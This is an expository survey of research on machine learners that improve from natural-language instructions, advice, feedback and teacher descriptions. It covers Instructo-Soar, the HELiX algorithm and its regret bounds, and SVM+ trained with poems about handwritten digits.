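# How machine learning agents learn from natural-language instruction, analogy and advice

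## What it means for a machine to learn from being told

Machine learning systems mostly acquire their skills from examples or by trial and error. They can also learn from natural language, changing their behaviour when a person states a goal, warns of a danger, explains a rule or compares a new task with a familiar one. Researchers study how a sentence can change a program's behaviour, how much practice it saves, and whether the program retains the knowledge when it no longer has access to the sentence.

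In a video game that shows only a grid of coloured squares, a player steers one square without knowing the rules and loses a life on touching a yellow one. Without help, the player can only find this out by dying, probably more than once, since a single death could be due to the colour, the place or the moment. A previous player could save those lives with the message "avoid yellow at all cost!" *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) uses this message as an example and compares how people and computer models play with and without such help.

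### Kinds of guidance

Several sorts of sentence could help this player, and they do different work.

- An instruction states what the learner is to do or achieve: "clear all the green squares".
- Advice is a recommendation, warning or fact about the task that the learner may use, test or override: "yellow squares kill".
- An analogy states that a new task or object corresponds to a familiar one, part by part: "this is like crossing a road, with the yellow squares as cars and the far edge as the pavement".
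- A hint is partial guidance on one problem, which the learner has during training and lacks at the final test: "on this level, push the boulder first".
- Language feedback is a comment in words on an attempt already made: "you died because you cut the corner past a yellow square".

One way to tell instruction from advice is to remove the words and check whether the learner still has a task. In a game that keeps no score, "clear all the green squares" is an instruction, because without it the player has no task. "Yellow squares kill" is advice, because without it the player has the same task and only loses more lives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) sorts the literature in this way. It calls a problem language-conditional if language forms part of its statement, and language-assisted if language only makes it easier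 to learn. *Select-to-Act* (2026) still uses the same division. The line is not sharp, though, because, as Luketina and colleagues point out, an agent could often solve the underlying problem without a full sequence of step-by-step instructions, and the sequence then serves as assistance.

Authors also differ in what they mean by "advice". Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, list papers that use the word for rules, constraints, preferences between actions, explanations or even demonstrations. They define it as any signal a teacher can send without performing the task, including a gesture or a button press. They separate general advice, which is complete in itself and can be given before learning starts, from contextual advice, which makes sense only at a particular moment. For example, a learner cannot use "not that way" unless it can tell which move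 the teacher meant. They also distinguish feedback that evaluates an action ("wrong") from feedback that corrects it ("wrong, go left"). If only one of four possible moves is right, the evaluation rules out one move, while the correction identifies the right one.

### The learners

A classifier assigns each input to one of several categories. It learns from labelled examples, such as pictures of squares marked "deadly" or "harmless", and researchers score it by the share of new inputs it classifies correctly. The training examples may come with a teacher's explanations that are unavailable when the classifier is used. Such extra information is called privileged information.

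A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting. At each step it observes a state s (here, where all the squares are), takes an action a (up, down, left or right) and receives a reward r, a number that scores the action or a whole attempt. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, usually a probability for every action in every state. The value Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less in this total. Exploration means trying actions other than the one with the highest current value to find out what they do. Commonly, the agent takes the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one now and then.

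In one standard algorithm, Q-learning, the agent adjusts a value after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where α is the learning rate, s′ the state that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Suppose all values start at zero, death brings a reward of −1 and ends the game, and α is 0.1. The first time the agent steps right onto a yellow square, the value of that step falls from 0 to −0.1. A second death in the same spot lowers it to −0.19. One death is therefore enough to make the agent prefer other moves in that exact position, except when exploration throws up the fatal one again. But an agent that stores its values state by state has learned nothing about a yellow square to its left, or one row further down. "Yellow squares kill" covers all of these at once. Neural networks can generalise between similar states, yet Luketina and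 colleagues still put the needs of reinforcement learning at millions or billions of interactions.

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts numbers inside the network called weights. A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, and it affects the output without changing the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on selected examples.

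### Where words can enter

Najar and Chetouani distinguish four stages at which a person's advice can act on a reinforcement learning agent: the reward, the value function, the policy and the final decision. In machine learning more broadly, advice can act on the input, the reward, the choice of actions to try, the set of hypotheses, the training data or the weights. How long its effect lasts depends heavily on which of these it acts on.

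The most direct route is through the agent's input. The agent receives the sentence along with the state, or in the prompt if it is a language model, and its behaviour depends on both. An agent that starts without any language must first learn what the words refer to in its world, which researchers call grounding, and this can take a lot of training. Colas and colleagues left conventional language-reading agents out of their comparison because these need thousands of episodes of play paired with text and cannot use a new message that they see only once. In both kinds of agent, the sentence affects behaviour only while it is in the input. If "avoid yellow" is deleted from the prompt, a language model with unchanged weights plays as it did before the message arrived.

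A program can also convert instructions into reward. It might turn "stay away from yellow" into a small penalty for every step beside a yellow square, and add it to the game's own score. Najar and Chetouani describe one version, R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + βĤ(s,a), where R is the task's reward, Ĥ is a model of the teacher's judgements, and β is a weight that shrinks over time. The agent learns from the penalty through its ordinary learning rule, so the penalty still affects its values after the teacher has gone. Once β is near zero, further play may remove this effect by moving the values towards what the game alone rewards, which is a safeguard if the warning was wrong.

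If advice only limits which actions the agent tries, the agent may not learn to avoid the blocked actions itself. A filter that blocks every step onto yellow keeps the agent alive, but the agent never experiences the penalty, so its value for that step stays at the initial zero. If the filter is removed, the agent may walk onto the first yellow square it meets. The lasting benefit is indirect, because the agent lives longer and gains more experience of everything else in the game.

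An agent that reasons about possible rules can use a sentence to narrow them down. In Colas and colleagues' model, the agent weighs candidate sets of rules by how well they fit both the play so far and the message it was given. "Avoid yellow" favours sets in which touching yellow is fatal, because someone who believed those rules would be more likely to write it. Enough harmless collisions with yellow could still outweigh the message. If the message were removed, it would no longer count as evidence, but the agent might keep a rule the message had helped it find if later experience supported that rule.

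Instructions have a more lasting effect when they are turned into training data, because the changes to the model's weights remain after the instructions are gone. A teacher's rule can supply labels for thousands of pictures, or a written comment can lead to a corrected answer that the model then imitates. However, the model learns the pattern in the examples, which may differ from the instruction. If every yellow square in the data is also large, for example, the model may learn size instead of colour.

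Guidance is internalised when it affects behaviour through the model's weights, with the text no longer present. Its trace must then be in the weight update, the difference between the model's parameters before and after training. Some methods aim to internalise a particular text. In context distillation, a model learns to answer without a text as it does when the text is in its prompt. Najar and Chetouani also describe older systems that build if-then rules into the value function. Internalised guidance is durable, which is a drawback when the guidance is false, because deleting the text no longer removes its effect.

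### Learning speed, final level and task difficulty

Learning speed is how few examples, attempts or steps a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Instruction may improve learning speed without improving final performance, or the reverse. The invented figures below show the percentage of games won by three learners after different amounts of practice. The first gets no advice. The second is told at the start that yellow squares kill. The third is told that two blue squares merge into a key, which doesn't help a beginner but opens up levels the other two learners never finish.

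| Games of practice | No advice | "Yellow squares kill" | "Two blue squares make a key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 80 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 100 | 70 | 70 | 90 |

The warning adds 25 points at the outset but nothing by the end, while the fact about the key adds nothing for the first 60 games but 20 points by the end. Which message helped more depends on the measure. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) sets out the usual ones. The warning has the larger initial gain, or jumpstart, but this describes performance before any learning has happened. The fact about the key leads to better final performance, but in real experiments it can be hard to tell when a learner has stopped improving. The time to reach a threshold depends on where the researchers set it. At 60% the warning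 saves 20 games, while at 80% only the learner told about the key reaches the threshold.

Total reward, the area under the learning curve, depends on both how fast an agent learns and the level it reaches. Averaged over the six rows, the warning scores 57.5, the key 49.2 and no advice 44.2. If all three continued at their final levels to 160 games, the key would come out narrowly ahead of the warning. Taylor and Stone therefore recommend this measure for tasks with a definite length, and recommend using several measures together in general. *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) follows that practice, with separate figures for average reward, for the first 50,000 steps and for 50,000 steps after learning has levelled off.

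Measures of how much instruction helps also depend on whether they count the learner's earlier training. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) uses the term strong transfer for comparisons that count it and weak transfer for those that don't. Taylor and Stone think counting it may be more appropriate when a human guides the agent, and observe that most of the methods they survey leave it out. When agents learn from language, the training left out is usually what taught them to read. A warning that saves 20 games is less impressive if the agent first played 10,000 to learn what "yellow" means, unless it can reuse the word in many other games.

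Task difficulty is how unlikely the learner is to succeed before it receives help. It depends on both the learner and the task, so a puzzle can be hard for one model and easy for its successor. Suppose a learner wins one attempt in 1,000 and receives a reward only for winning. About nine times in ten, it will go 100 attempts without a reward and so have nothing to learn from. With a hint that raises its chance to one in ten, the first win takes ten attempts on average. Verbal help therefore mostly saves time on easy tasks, but on hard ones learning may not start without it.

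### From the Advice Taker to instructable agents

The ambition is nearly as old as the field. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that one might teach a machine English and then bring it up like a child. In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959) made a more definite proposal, the Advice Taker, a program whose behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it". The statements would be in a formal language, probably a form of logic, rather than English. McCarthy noted that programmers direct a computer mainly through sequences of orders, whereas people direct each other mainly by describing the situation, with a few orders to say what is wanted. A description lets the listener use what it already knows, and the speaker needs to know less about the listener. For example, a reasoner that has a map and is told "yellow squares kill" can plan a detour that nobody mentioned.

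McCarthy's ultimate goal was a program that learns from experience as effectively as people do, but he held that to be able to learn something, a program "must first be capable of being told it". He had also seen that clear successes come too rarely in difficult tasks, so the machine needs some notion of partial success.

In the discussion printed with the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the idea half-baked. He mainly objected that a machine with millions of facts in memory would have to pick out the few relevant to its problem, and he doubted that any program could. McCarthy replied that the paper's example was meant to show the kinds of reasoning involved, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose at that small scale. Bar-Hillel's objection still matters because a program can't use a stored statement until it recognises a situation to which the statement applies.

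In *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, Huffman and Laird (1995) built Instructo-Soar, a simulated robot that takes instructions in simple English. It works in a room with tables, coloured blocks, buttons, a magnet and a light, and it asks for help when it does not know what to do next. Huffman and Laird call the central difficulty the transfer problem, which is how to draw general knowledge from an instruction about one situation. Suppose an instructor wants an office door held open and tells the agent to pick up a red block and drop it beside the door. An agent that memorises this will look for a red block whenever a door needs holding. To learn the general rule, it has to drop the conditions that the object be red and a block, and add one the instructor left out, that the object be heavy enough to keep the door in place, say more than five pounds.

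Instructo-Soar does this by explaining each instruction to itself. It simulates the step using its knowledge of the room, checks whether the step leads to the goal, and keeps only the conditions that the simulation needed. It cannot do this the first time it runs a new procedure, such as picking up a block, because it has not yet learned the procedure's goal. It therefore memorises the steps by rote, guesses the goal from what has changed in the room, asks the instructor to confirm the guess, and explains the steps afterwards. It turns "Move to the yellow table" into a rule to move to whichever table holds the object, provided the object is small and the gripper is open. When Huffman and Laird removed some of its background knowledge, such as the fact that a hand closed around a block holds it, the explanations failed. The agent then resorted to guessing and produced a rule that was both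 too narrow (blocks only) and too broad (blocks of any size).

The agent learns more from a command when the instructor gives a reason for it. When told never to grasp green blocks, the agent asks why. If the instructor only tells it to trust the command, the agent learns to avoid holding green blocks. If the instructor says that green blocks are explosive, the agent learns to avoid grasping anything explosive, so it also avoids grasping blue blocks if it is later told that they are explosive.

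Huffman and Laird set eleven requirements for a flexibly instructable agent, and their own agent met seven, some only partly. It could not recover from wrong knowledge, so an instructor could not teach it a rule first and the exceptions later. The evidence is mostly demonstrations, including one scenario of 100 instructions in a small world with perfect perception, and no standard set of problems existed for comparing the agent with other systems. Mohan, Kirk and Laird (2016), in *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction*, applied the approach to a table-top robot that learned to move, shift and store objects, though the reported results came from a simulation of the robot.

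### Three questions for every study

Instructo-Soar stored what it learned as readable rules, so Huffman and Laird could see exactly how the agent had interpreted a sentence and which condition was missing. Neural networks don't store what they learn in this form, so claims about what they have learned from words need more indirect evidence.

The first test is whether the learner improved. In the yellow-square game, this requires a second learner with the same practice but no message, and a measure that suits the claim, whether that is a faster start or a higher final score.

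An agent may improve after receiving a message for reasons unrelated to what the message says. Any message might make a player more cautious, and a longer prompt may change a language model's answers whatever the prompt is about. A false message can serve as a control. If "avoid green" helps as much as "avoid yellow" in a game where only yellow kills the player, the meaning of the advice did not cause the improvement.

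The simplest way to check what the agent has learned is to remove the message, put yellow squares in a new level and see whether the agent avoids them. Researchers can also use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a stated fact, such as which colour is deadly, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't prove that the agent uses it when it moves.

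## Mathematical results on how much language feedback can shorten learning

A comment on a failed attempt shortens learning if it rules out possibilities that the learner would otherwise have to test one at a time. In a simple problem, one can count these possibilities and calculate how much practice the comment saves. Xu, Nie and colleagues built a general theory on this idea, first circulated in June 2025, in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2026). They give conditions under which a learner can improve from comments alone, and a measure of how much the content of the comments matters.

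### A learner that never sees its score

In their model, the learner repeatedly chooses an action from a fixed set and receives a comment in words. Each action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the researchers use to score the learner but never show to it. Each action counts as one attempt, even if it is a whole piece of work, such as a five-step solution to a mathematics problem.

A hypothesis is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward for every action and the comments each action would receive. For a film recommender, it might describe one viewer's tastes. The learner can work out the rewards a hypothesis implies but does not need a model of how the commenter produces comments.

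The learner compares comments with hypotheses using a verifier loss, ℓ(a,o,η), which is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly hypothesis η fits comment o on action a. A loss of 0 means only that the hypothesis and the comment do not conflict, so a false hypothesis can also score 0. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner calls heads and the comment is "match", the hypothesis that the chance is 0 receives a loss of 1, because a coin that never lands heads could not have matched the call. The other two hypotheses receive a loss of 0.

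Regret is the total reward that the learner misses by not taking the best action every time. Over T attempts,

Regret(T) = Σ (R_max − E[R_t])

where R_max is the best available reward and E[R_t] the expected reward at attempt t. If success earns 1 and failure 0, regret is the expected number of failures. Theorists call an algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret per attempt shrinks towards zero, even though it may fail many times along the way.

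The last definition, the transfer eluder dimension, measures how long a learner can keep meeting actions whose reward is still in doubt. Suppose a learner has received comments on several actions and is considering another. The new action is independent of the earlier ones if two hypotheses can agree on all the comments so far and still disagree about the new action's reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it. In symbols, action a is ε-independent of a₁, …, aₙ if some pair of hypotheses η and η′ satisfies

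Σ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ,O,η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε² and |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε

Here O is a comment that would arise if η′ were true, ℓ_min is the lowest expected loss any hypothesis achieves on such comments, and r_η(a) is the reward that η implies for a. The first condition means η fits the comments η′ would produce, up to a tolerance ε. The new version uses comments as the evidence about rewards, whereas the older eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, uses rewards in both conditions.

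### Four kinds of comment on one problem

In the main example, the learner must find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, with S options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With S = 10 and L = 5, the problem resembles a five-digit combination lock with 10⁵ = 100,000 hypotheses. Suppose the solution is 4-1-7-2-9 and the learner first tries 4-1-3-2-9, which goes wrong at step 3.

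| Comment | Hypotheses left after this comment | Most failures before success | Transfer eluder dimension, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 99,999 | 99,999 | S^L = 100,000 |
| "The first error is at step 3" | 900 | 45 | S × L = 50 |
| "The first error is at step 3, which should be 7" | 100 | 5 | L = 5 |
| "The solution is 4-1-7-2-9" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues prove the orders of magnitude in the last column for a tolerance ε below 1/(2L). The two middle columns come from direct counting and assume a learner that receives accurate comments and always tries a sequence that fits all of them.

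"Wrong" eliminates only the sequence that the learner tried, so the learner has to go through the list and will need about 50,000 attempts on average. Learning that the first error is in step 3 eliminates far more. It confirms steps 1 and 2, which leaves 1,000 sequences, and rules out one option for step 3, which leaves 900. The learner can then solve the steps one after another, with at most nine failures at each. A sixth step would therefore add at most nine failures, whereas it would make the search ten times longer for a learner told only "wrong".

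A correction also gives the right option for step 3, leaving 100 sequences. The learner no longer has to search within a step, so five corrections would be enough even with a million options per step. A demonstration leaves a single hypothesis, regardless of the number of steps.

Najar and Chetouani distinguish between evaluating an action and correcting it, but a correction does not always give the learner more information. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the learner has to find a string of L zeros and ones, and the comment marks each position right or wrong. One such comment identifies the whole string, because a wrong zero must be a one, so corrections would add nothing. A learner told only whether the whole string is right faces 2^L possibilities, more than a million for 20 positions.

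The general result is more modest than these examples. Suppose that whenever two hypotheses imply different rewards for an action, the comments on that action let the learner tell them apart. Then the transfer eluder dimension, with suitable scaling of the loss, is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension. By this measure, comments that carry at least the information in the reward cannot make the problem harder. This guarantee does not cover comments without useful content, and for random text the transfer eluder dimension is infinite.

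### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues also provide an algorithm, HELiX, short for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration. It works as follows:

1. Start with every hypothesis and take a random action.
2. After each comment, calculate every hypothesis's average verifier loss so far. Discard any hypothesis whose average exceeds the lowest one by more than a set tolerance.
3. If some action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, take it.
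4. Otherwise, find the remaining hypothesis that offers the highest reward, take the best action under it, and return to step 2 with the new comment.

In step 4 the learner is deliberately optimistic. If the hypothesis is right, the learner earns a high reward, and if the hypothesis is wrong, the comment may help eliminate it.

The regret of HELiX grows no faster than

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

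up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that differ in how they fit comments. The bound on average regret per attempt therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many attempts. For one well-behaved verifier loss, a squared error, Xu and colleagues improve the exponent of T from 3/4 to 1/2, and halving then takes four times as many.

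This guarantee is weak for a problem as simple as the lock. When comments locate the first error, d is about 50. Even without the constants and logarithms, T^(3/4) × √50 is larger than T, the number of attempts, until T reaches 2,500, so before then the bound tells us nothing useful. Direct counting shows that the learner fails at most 45 times. The theorem is looser because it also has to cover noisy comments and much less orderly problems.

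A large dimension also doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Suppose every comment names the best action, while the rewards of the other actions could be anything. The dimension is then infinite because the learner never finds out those rewards, but the learner can still succeed on its second attempt. HELiX handles this case through step 3. Xu and colleagues don't determine the minimum regret for a given kind of comment, so their theory can show that comments are sufficient for fast learning, but not that poorer comments prevent it.

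A language model can't list every hypothesis, so the practical version of HELiX is an approximation. The model proposes three hypotheses with an action for each, then scores every action under every hypothesis. The program takes the action that has the top score under all three hypotheses or, if there is none, the action with the highest single score. Xu and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two games, against a baseline in which the model produced one line of reasoning and one action per turn.

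In Battleship, the agent had 20 turns to find and sink three hidden ships on each of 20 maps. The comments reported hits, misses and the type of ship, while a hidden score gave, for example, 0.5 for a hit that did not sink a ship. In Minesweeper, the agent had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares, and the hidden score gave 0.2 for each safe choice, 1.0 for clearing the board and −0.2 for an invalid move. HELiX accumulated more reward than the baseline in both games, though Xu and colleagues show the rewards only as curves, without totals. It also used more tokens (words or pieces of words) than the baseline, 4.02 times as many in Battleship (about 2.8 million against 0.7 million) and 3.73 times as many in Minesweeper. A version without step 3 used even more tokens than full HELiX but accumulated less reward, so computation alone does not explain the advantage. A fairer comparison would also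 let the baseline use four times as many tokens, for instance by sampling several actions and taking a vote.

These experiments compare ways of choosing an action. In each game, all the agents received the same kind of comment, so the experiments don't test whether richer comments shorten learning as much as the lock example predicts.

### When the assumptions fail

The regret bound assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, that the learner can interpret the comments, and that the comments are unbiased.

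If the learner's list for step 3 of the lock omits the digit 7, accurate comments will eventually conflict with every sequence it can consider. HELiX would keep the sequences that conflicted least with the comments and go on failing. This is a real risk for a language model that proposes only three hypotheses at a time. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's proposals in about 96% of steps. They offer this as support for the third assumption, but it is at least as relevant to the first. The sample is also small, and Battleship is a familiar game with simple rules.

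Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, had already analysed a similar risk for classifiers. They treat an explanation as a constraint on how a classifier may use its input, such as "feature 1 must matter more than feature 2". The constraint rules out classifiers that violate it, so fewer labelled examples are enough to choose among the rest. For one class of linear classifiers with many input features, an explanation that fixes the direction of the rule to within 6 degrees reduces the term in the error bound that reflects the size of the class to about a tenth. Without the explanation, the same reduction would take a hundred times as many labels. But if the best rule lies 10 degrees from the direction the explanation gives, the constraint excludes it, however many labels the learner has. Pukdee and colleagues therefore allow some slack in the constraint,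 which saves fewer labels. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, cite this work alongside Xu and colleagues' as theoretical evidence for text feedback, although its explanations are numerical constraints and its learner is a classifier, as in theorems on convergence rates with privileged information.

The second assumption, that the learner can interpret comments, also fails in practice. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) studied a film-recommendation task where an agent must discover a user's requirements, such as a decade or a genre. Part of the program decides whether a comment contradicts the requirements under test. The agent eventually made a successful recommendation in 57% of runs when fixed rules made this decision, and in 21% when a language model did.

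The third assumption means that, on average, the true hypothesis must fit the comments at least as well as any other. Suppose the learner tries 4-6-3-2-9 on the lock. The first error is at step 2, but the comment is "the first error is at step 3". If the learner takes this as fact, it keeps 900 sequences, all beginning with 4-6, and rules out the solution. Its next attempt also begins with 4-6, and an accurate comment on it ("the first error is at step 2") then contradicts all 900.

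HELiX can recover from such a false comment because it compares average losses. For comments that locate an error, the loss is the squared distance between the named step and the step the hypothesis predicts, divided by L². The false comment adds 1/25, or 0.04, to the true sequence's total loss. Each later accurate comment on an attempt beginning 4-6 adds at least that much to the total for every sequence beginning with 4-6, and nothing to the total for the true sequence. After two accurate comments, the true sequence therefore has a lower average loss than any of those sequences. HELiX's tolerance in step 2 has to be wide enough to keep the true sequence until then, but a wide tolerance also keeps many false hypotheses.

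Averaging cannot correct a consistent error. If the teacher always overlooks mistakes at step 2, the true sequence incurs a loss every time the learner makes a mistake there, and further comments add to the evidence against it. Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that the truth has the minimum expected loss, letting its loss exceed the minimum by up to Δ. They state that this adds a term to the regret bound that grows linearly with the number of attempts, at a rate of order √Δ. A Δ of 0.01 could reduce reward by around 0.1 per attempt, up to a constant. If the learner also misjudges the rewards implied by a hypothesis by up to δ, the bound rises by a further 2δ per attempt. With δ = 0.05, that is a loss of up to 10 units of reward over 100 attempts. The guarantee weakens gradually as these errors grow, but it no longer ensures that average regret approaches zero.

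An agent can also limit the damage by testing a comment before relying on it. TRACE, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, tries several actions that satisfy a requirement named in a comment. It drops the requirement at the first contradiction and adopts it if none appears. On the lock, it would try a few sequences beginning with 4-6 and then abandon that beginning, so the false comment would waste a few attempts. If each test has a 30% chance of exposing a false requirement, about 17% of false requirements survive five tests and 0.5% survive fifteen.

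Li and colleagues prove that when comments reveal only contradictions, the number of proposals to test grows roughly in proportion to H, the number of candidate requirements. If comments also name violated requirements, the number depends instead on K/p, where K is the number of true requirements and p is the chance that an informative comment reveals a missing one. They tested this on Mastermind, a code-breaking game much like the lock, with three positions and between 3 and 20 colours. As H rose from 9 to 60, the agent that was told only about contradictions tested more proposals, from an average of 9 to 51, and its success rate fell from 100% to 74%. The agent that was also told which requirement was violated went from 4 tests to 18 and still succeeded in 99% of games. Naming the requirement helped a great deal, but the number of tests still grew with H, which it should not do if p stays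 constant.

Their proof assumes that every named requirement is true, so the evidence on false comments is experimental. In the film task, Li and colleagues replaced each named requirement with a false one half the time. TRACE succeeded in 60% of runs, against 8% for the best method that adopted requirements immediately. False requirements don't explain all of that gap, since without them the figures were 90% and 23%. The rules for detecting contradictions also remained reliable throughout, but the fall from 57% to 21% shows that this can't be assumed.

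*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which studies how to match users with language models, finds misleading comments less harmful. Each unit of informative language lowers its regret bound by up to one unit, and each unit of misleading language raises it by at most one. This holds when language only adjusts the learner's estimates, not when the learner permanently discards whatever a comment contradicts.

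### Changing situations, new problems, weights and cost

Xu and colleagues' theorem concerns a learner that faces the same problem at every attempt. They sketch an extension in which the situation varies between attempts, but not one in which the learner's own actions change it. In most games, including the two in the experiments, the player's actions do change the situation. In Battleship, for example, once a player has fired at a square, firing there again gains nothing. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to those experimental results, or to an agent in the yellow-square game whose early move determines which dangers it meets later.

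How much feedback helps also depends on whether the learner needs one answer or a rule for producing answers. In the lock example, a demonstration ends the search because the same solution works next time. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) considers learners that must predict the result of a multi-step calculation for a series of different inputs. When each step follows a linear rule with d inputs and an adversary picks the examples, the adversary can force on the order of d² mistakes, even if the learner sees all the intermediate steps after each prediction. Seeing the steps helps more when the examples are random. The learner then needs on the order of d examples, while the earlier upper bound was of order d². The large savings in the lock example therefore depend partly on the learner having only one solution to find.

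In HELiX, comments change which hypotheses the learner considers, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Song and colleagues study training that does change the weights. They show that a model with a small success rate p needs on the order of 1/p attempts to estimate even one component of the weight update reliably from rewards alone. A model guessing randomly on the lock would need on the order of 100,000 attempts. They also show that training a model to predict the comments can supply information that rare rewards lack, but this result assumes idealised conditions, with a simplified model and a fixed batch of early attempts. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies the transfer eluder dimension to a training method that uses critiques, and derives an exponential saving by comparing the dimensions with and without critiques. The argument requires that critiques distinguish any two hypotheses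 that differ in reward.

Finally, the theory measures only the number of attempts, not the work of producing comments. A program can often check whether an answer is right, while a demonstration requires someone who can solve the problem. In the worst case on the lock, the learner needs 45 comments that locate an error or 5 that correct one. If the attempts take no work, corrections save work overall only when one correction takes less than nine times as much work as locating an error. A single demonstration saves more only if it takes less work than five corrections.

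## Classifiers trained with a teacher's descriptions and metaphors

In the theory above, comments speed up learning by ruling out wrong answers, but a teacher can also describe the training examples in words that rule nothing out. In 2009 Vladimir Vapnik, Akshay Vashist and Natalia Pavlovitch published an experiment in which the descriptions were poems. Vapnik had developed the support vector machine, or SVM, a common type of classifier, and Pavlovitch was a professor of Russian poetry. Their classifier learned to tell handwritten fives from eights, and it made fewer errors when its training images came with grades based on the poems. Researchers disagree about why such grades help and how often.

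### Poems about fives and eights

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers shrank them to 10 × 10 pixels, so each became a list of 100 numbers. Pavlovitch wrote a short piece about each of 100 training images. Nautilus' *Teaching Me Softly* (2013), a magazine article about the work, quotes one on a five: "He is running. He is flying. He is looking ahead. He is swift." The same five then throws a spear and turns into a snake about to bite. Pavlovitch calls another five "a regular nice creature". These metaphors describe single digits rather than drawing analogies between whole tasks.

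Pavlovitch then graded every image on 21 attributes derived from the poems. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, lists five: two-part-ness (graded 0 to 5), tilting to the right (0 to 3), stability (0 to 3), uniformity (0 to 3) and aggressiveness (0 to 2). For each training image, the algorithm received the 21 grades, 100 pixel values and a label, but not the poems. The grades were privileged information, so the finished classifier sorted the test images by their pixels alone.

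Some of the attributes are not very poetic. Tilt describes a digit's shape, and two-part-ness probably comes close to separating an eight, which has two loops, from a five. An improvement from using all 21 grades together therefore doesn't show that the snake or the spear helped.

Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, repeated the comparison with the original data. They averaged over 100 runs on subsets of the 100 training digits and got error rates similar to the original ones, both with and without the grades, though they report the rates only in a plot. The calculation is therefore reproducible, but they used Pavlovitch's own grades, so the result doesn't show that another teacher's descriptions would help.

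Lapin and colleagues also call the original setup idealistic. In it, the researchers chose the algorithm's settings using a separate set of labelled digits so large that the choice was close to optimal. In practice, someone with that many labelled digits would train on most of them. The saving in training examples was calculated without counting this separate set.

Pavlovitch also wrote a second set of descriptions, based on the opposites of yin and yang. *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, an undated set of slides by Vapnik, shows samples in which one digit is "a sportsman or a warrior" and another is a young man absorbed in his career. Its 31 graded codes include masculine, hot, mysterious and "water flowing". According to Nautilus, these descriptions worked about as well as the poems, so the particular metaphors evidently mattered little. But the same person wrote both sets about the same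 kind of image, and both may have recorded something simpler, such as which digits were badly written.

### How SVM+ uses the grades

An SVM gives each image a score, w·z + b, where z is the list of pixel values (or a transformed version of it), w is a list of coefficients and b is a constant. A positive score means one digit and a negative score the other. Let y be +1 for a five and −1 for an eight. Then y times the score is positive whenever the classifier is right, and training asks for at least 1, to leave a margin for safety. Where an example can't reach 1 without spoiling the rule for the others, the SVM allows a shortfall, called slack and written ξ. It minimises

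½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

where the first term favours a wide margin and C sets the price of slack. With 100 training images, the SVM has to find 100 slacks as well as w and b, and the only evidence for each slack is a single image.

The version that Vapnik and his colleagues used, called SVM+, calculates the slack from the teacher's grades. If gᵢ is the list of grades for image i, the slack is v·gᵢ + d, where v holds one coefficient per attribute and d is a constant. SVM+ minimises

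½(‖w‖² + γ‖v‖²) + C Σ (v·gᵢ + d)

subject to yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (v·gᵢ + d) and v·gᵢ + d ≥ 0

and finds w, b, v and d together. In this simplest form, 22 numbers (21 coefficients and a constant) replace 100 separate slacks. The setting γ limits how strongly the slack can depend on the grades.

Suppose the slack comes out as 0.4 times the grade for tilt. An upright digit, with a tilt of 0, gets no slack and must score at least 1 on the correct side. A digit with the top grade of 3 gets a slack of 1.2, so it may score as low as −0.2, slightly on the wrong side. Training in effect treats sloping digits as hard, so the rule for pixels doesn't have to fit them all. After training, the researchers keep only w and b, which can classify new digits without grades.

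Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, describe this as correcting the learner's measure of similarity. An ordinary SVM compares training images by their pixels. SVM+ also compares the teacher's descriptions of them, so two sloping fives that share few dark pixels still get similar slack if the teacher graded them alike.

SVM+ can disregard the descriptions if they don't help. Gavrilov notes that its possible solutions include the ordinary SVM's, which it approaches as γ shrinks to zero. But SVM+ has four settings to tune instead of two, so it benefits especially from a large set of digits for tuning. The comparison with an ordinary SVM may therefore have favored it more than everyday use would.

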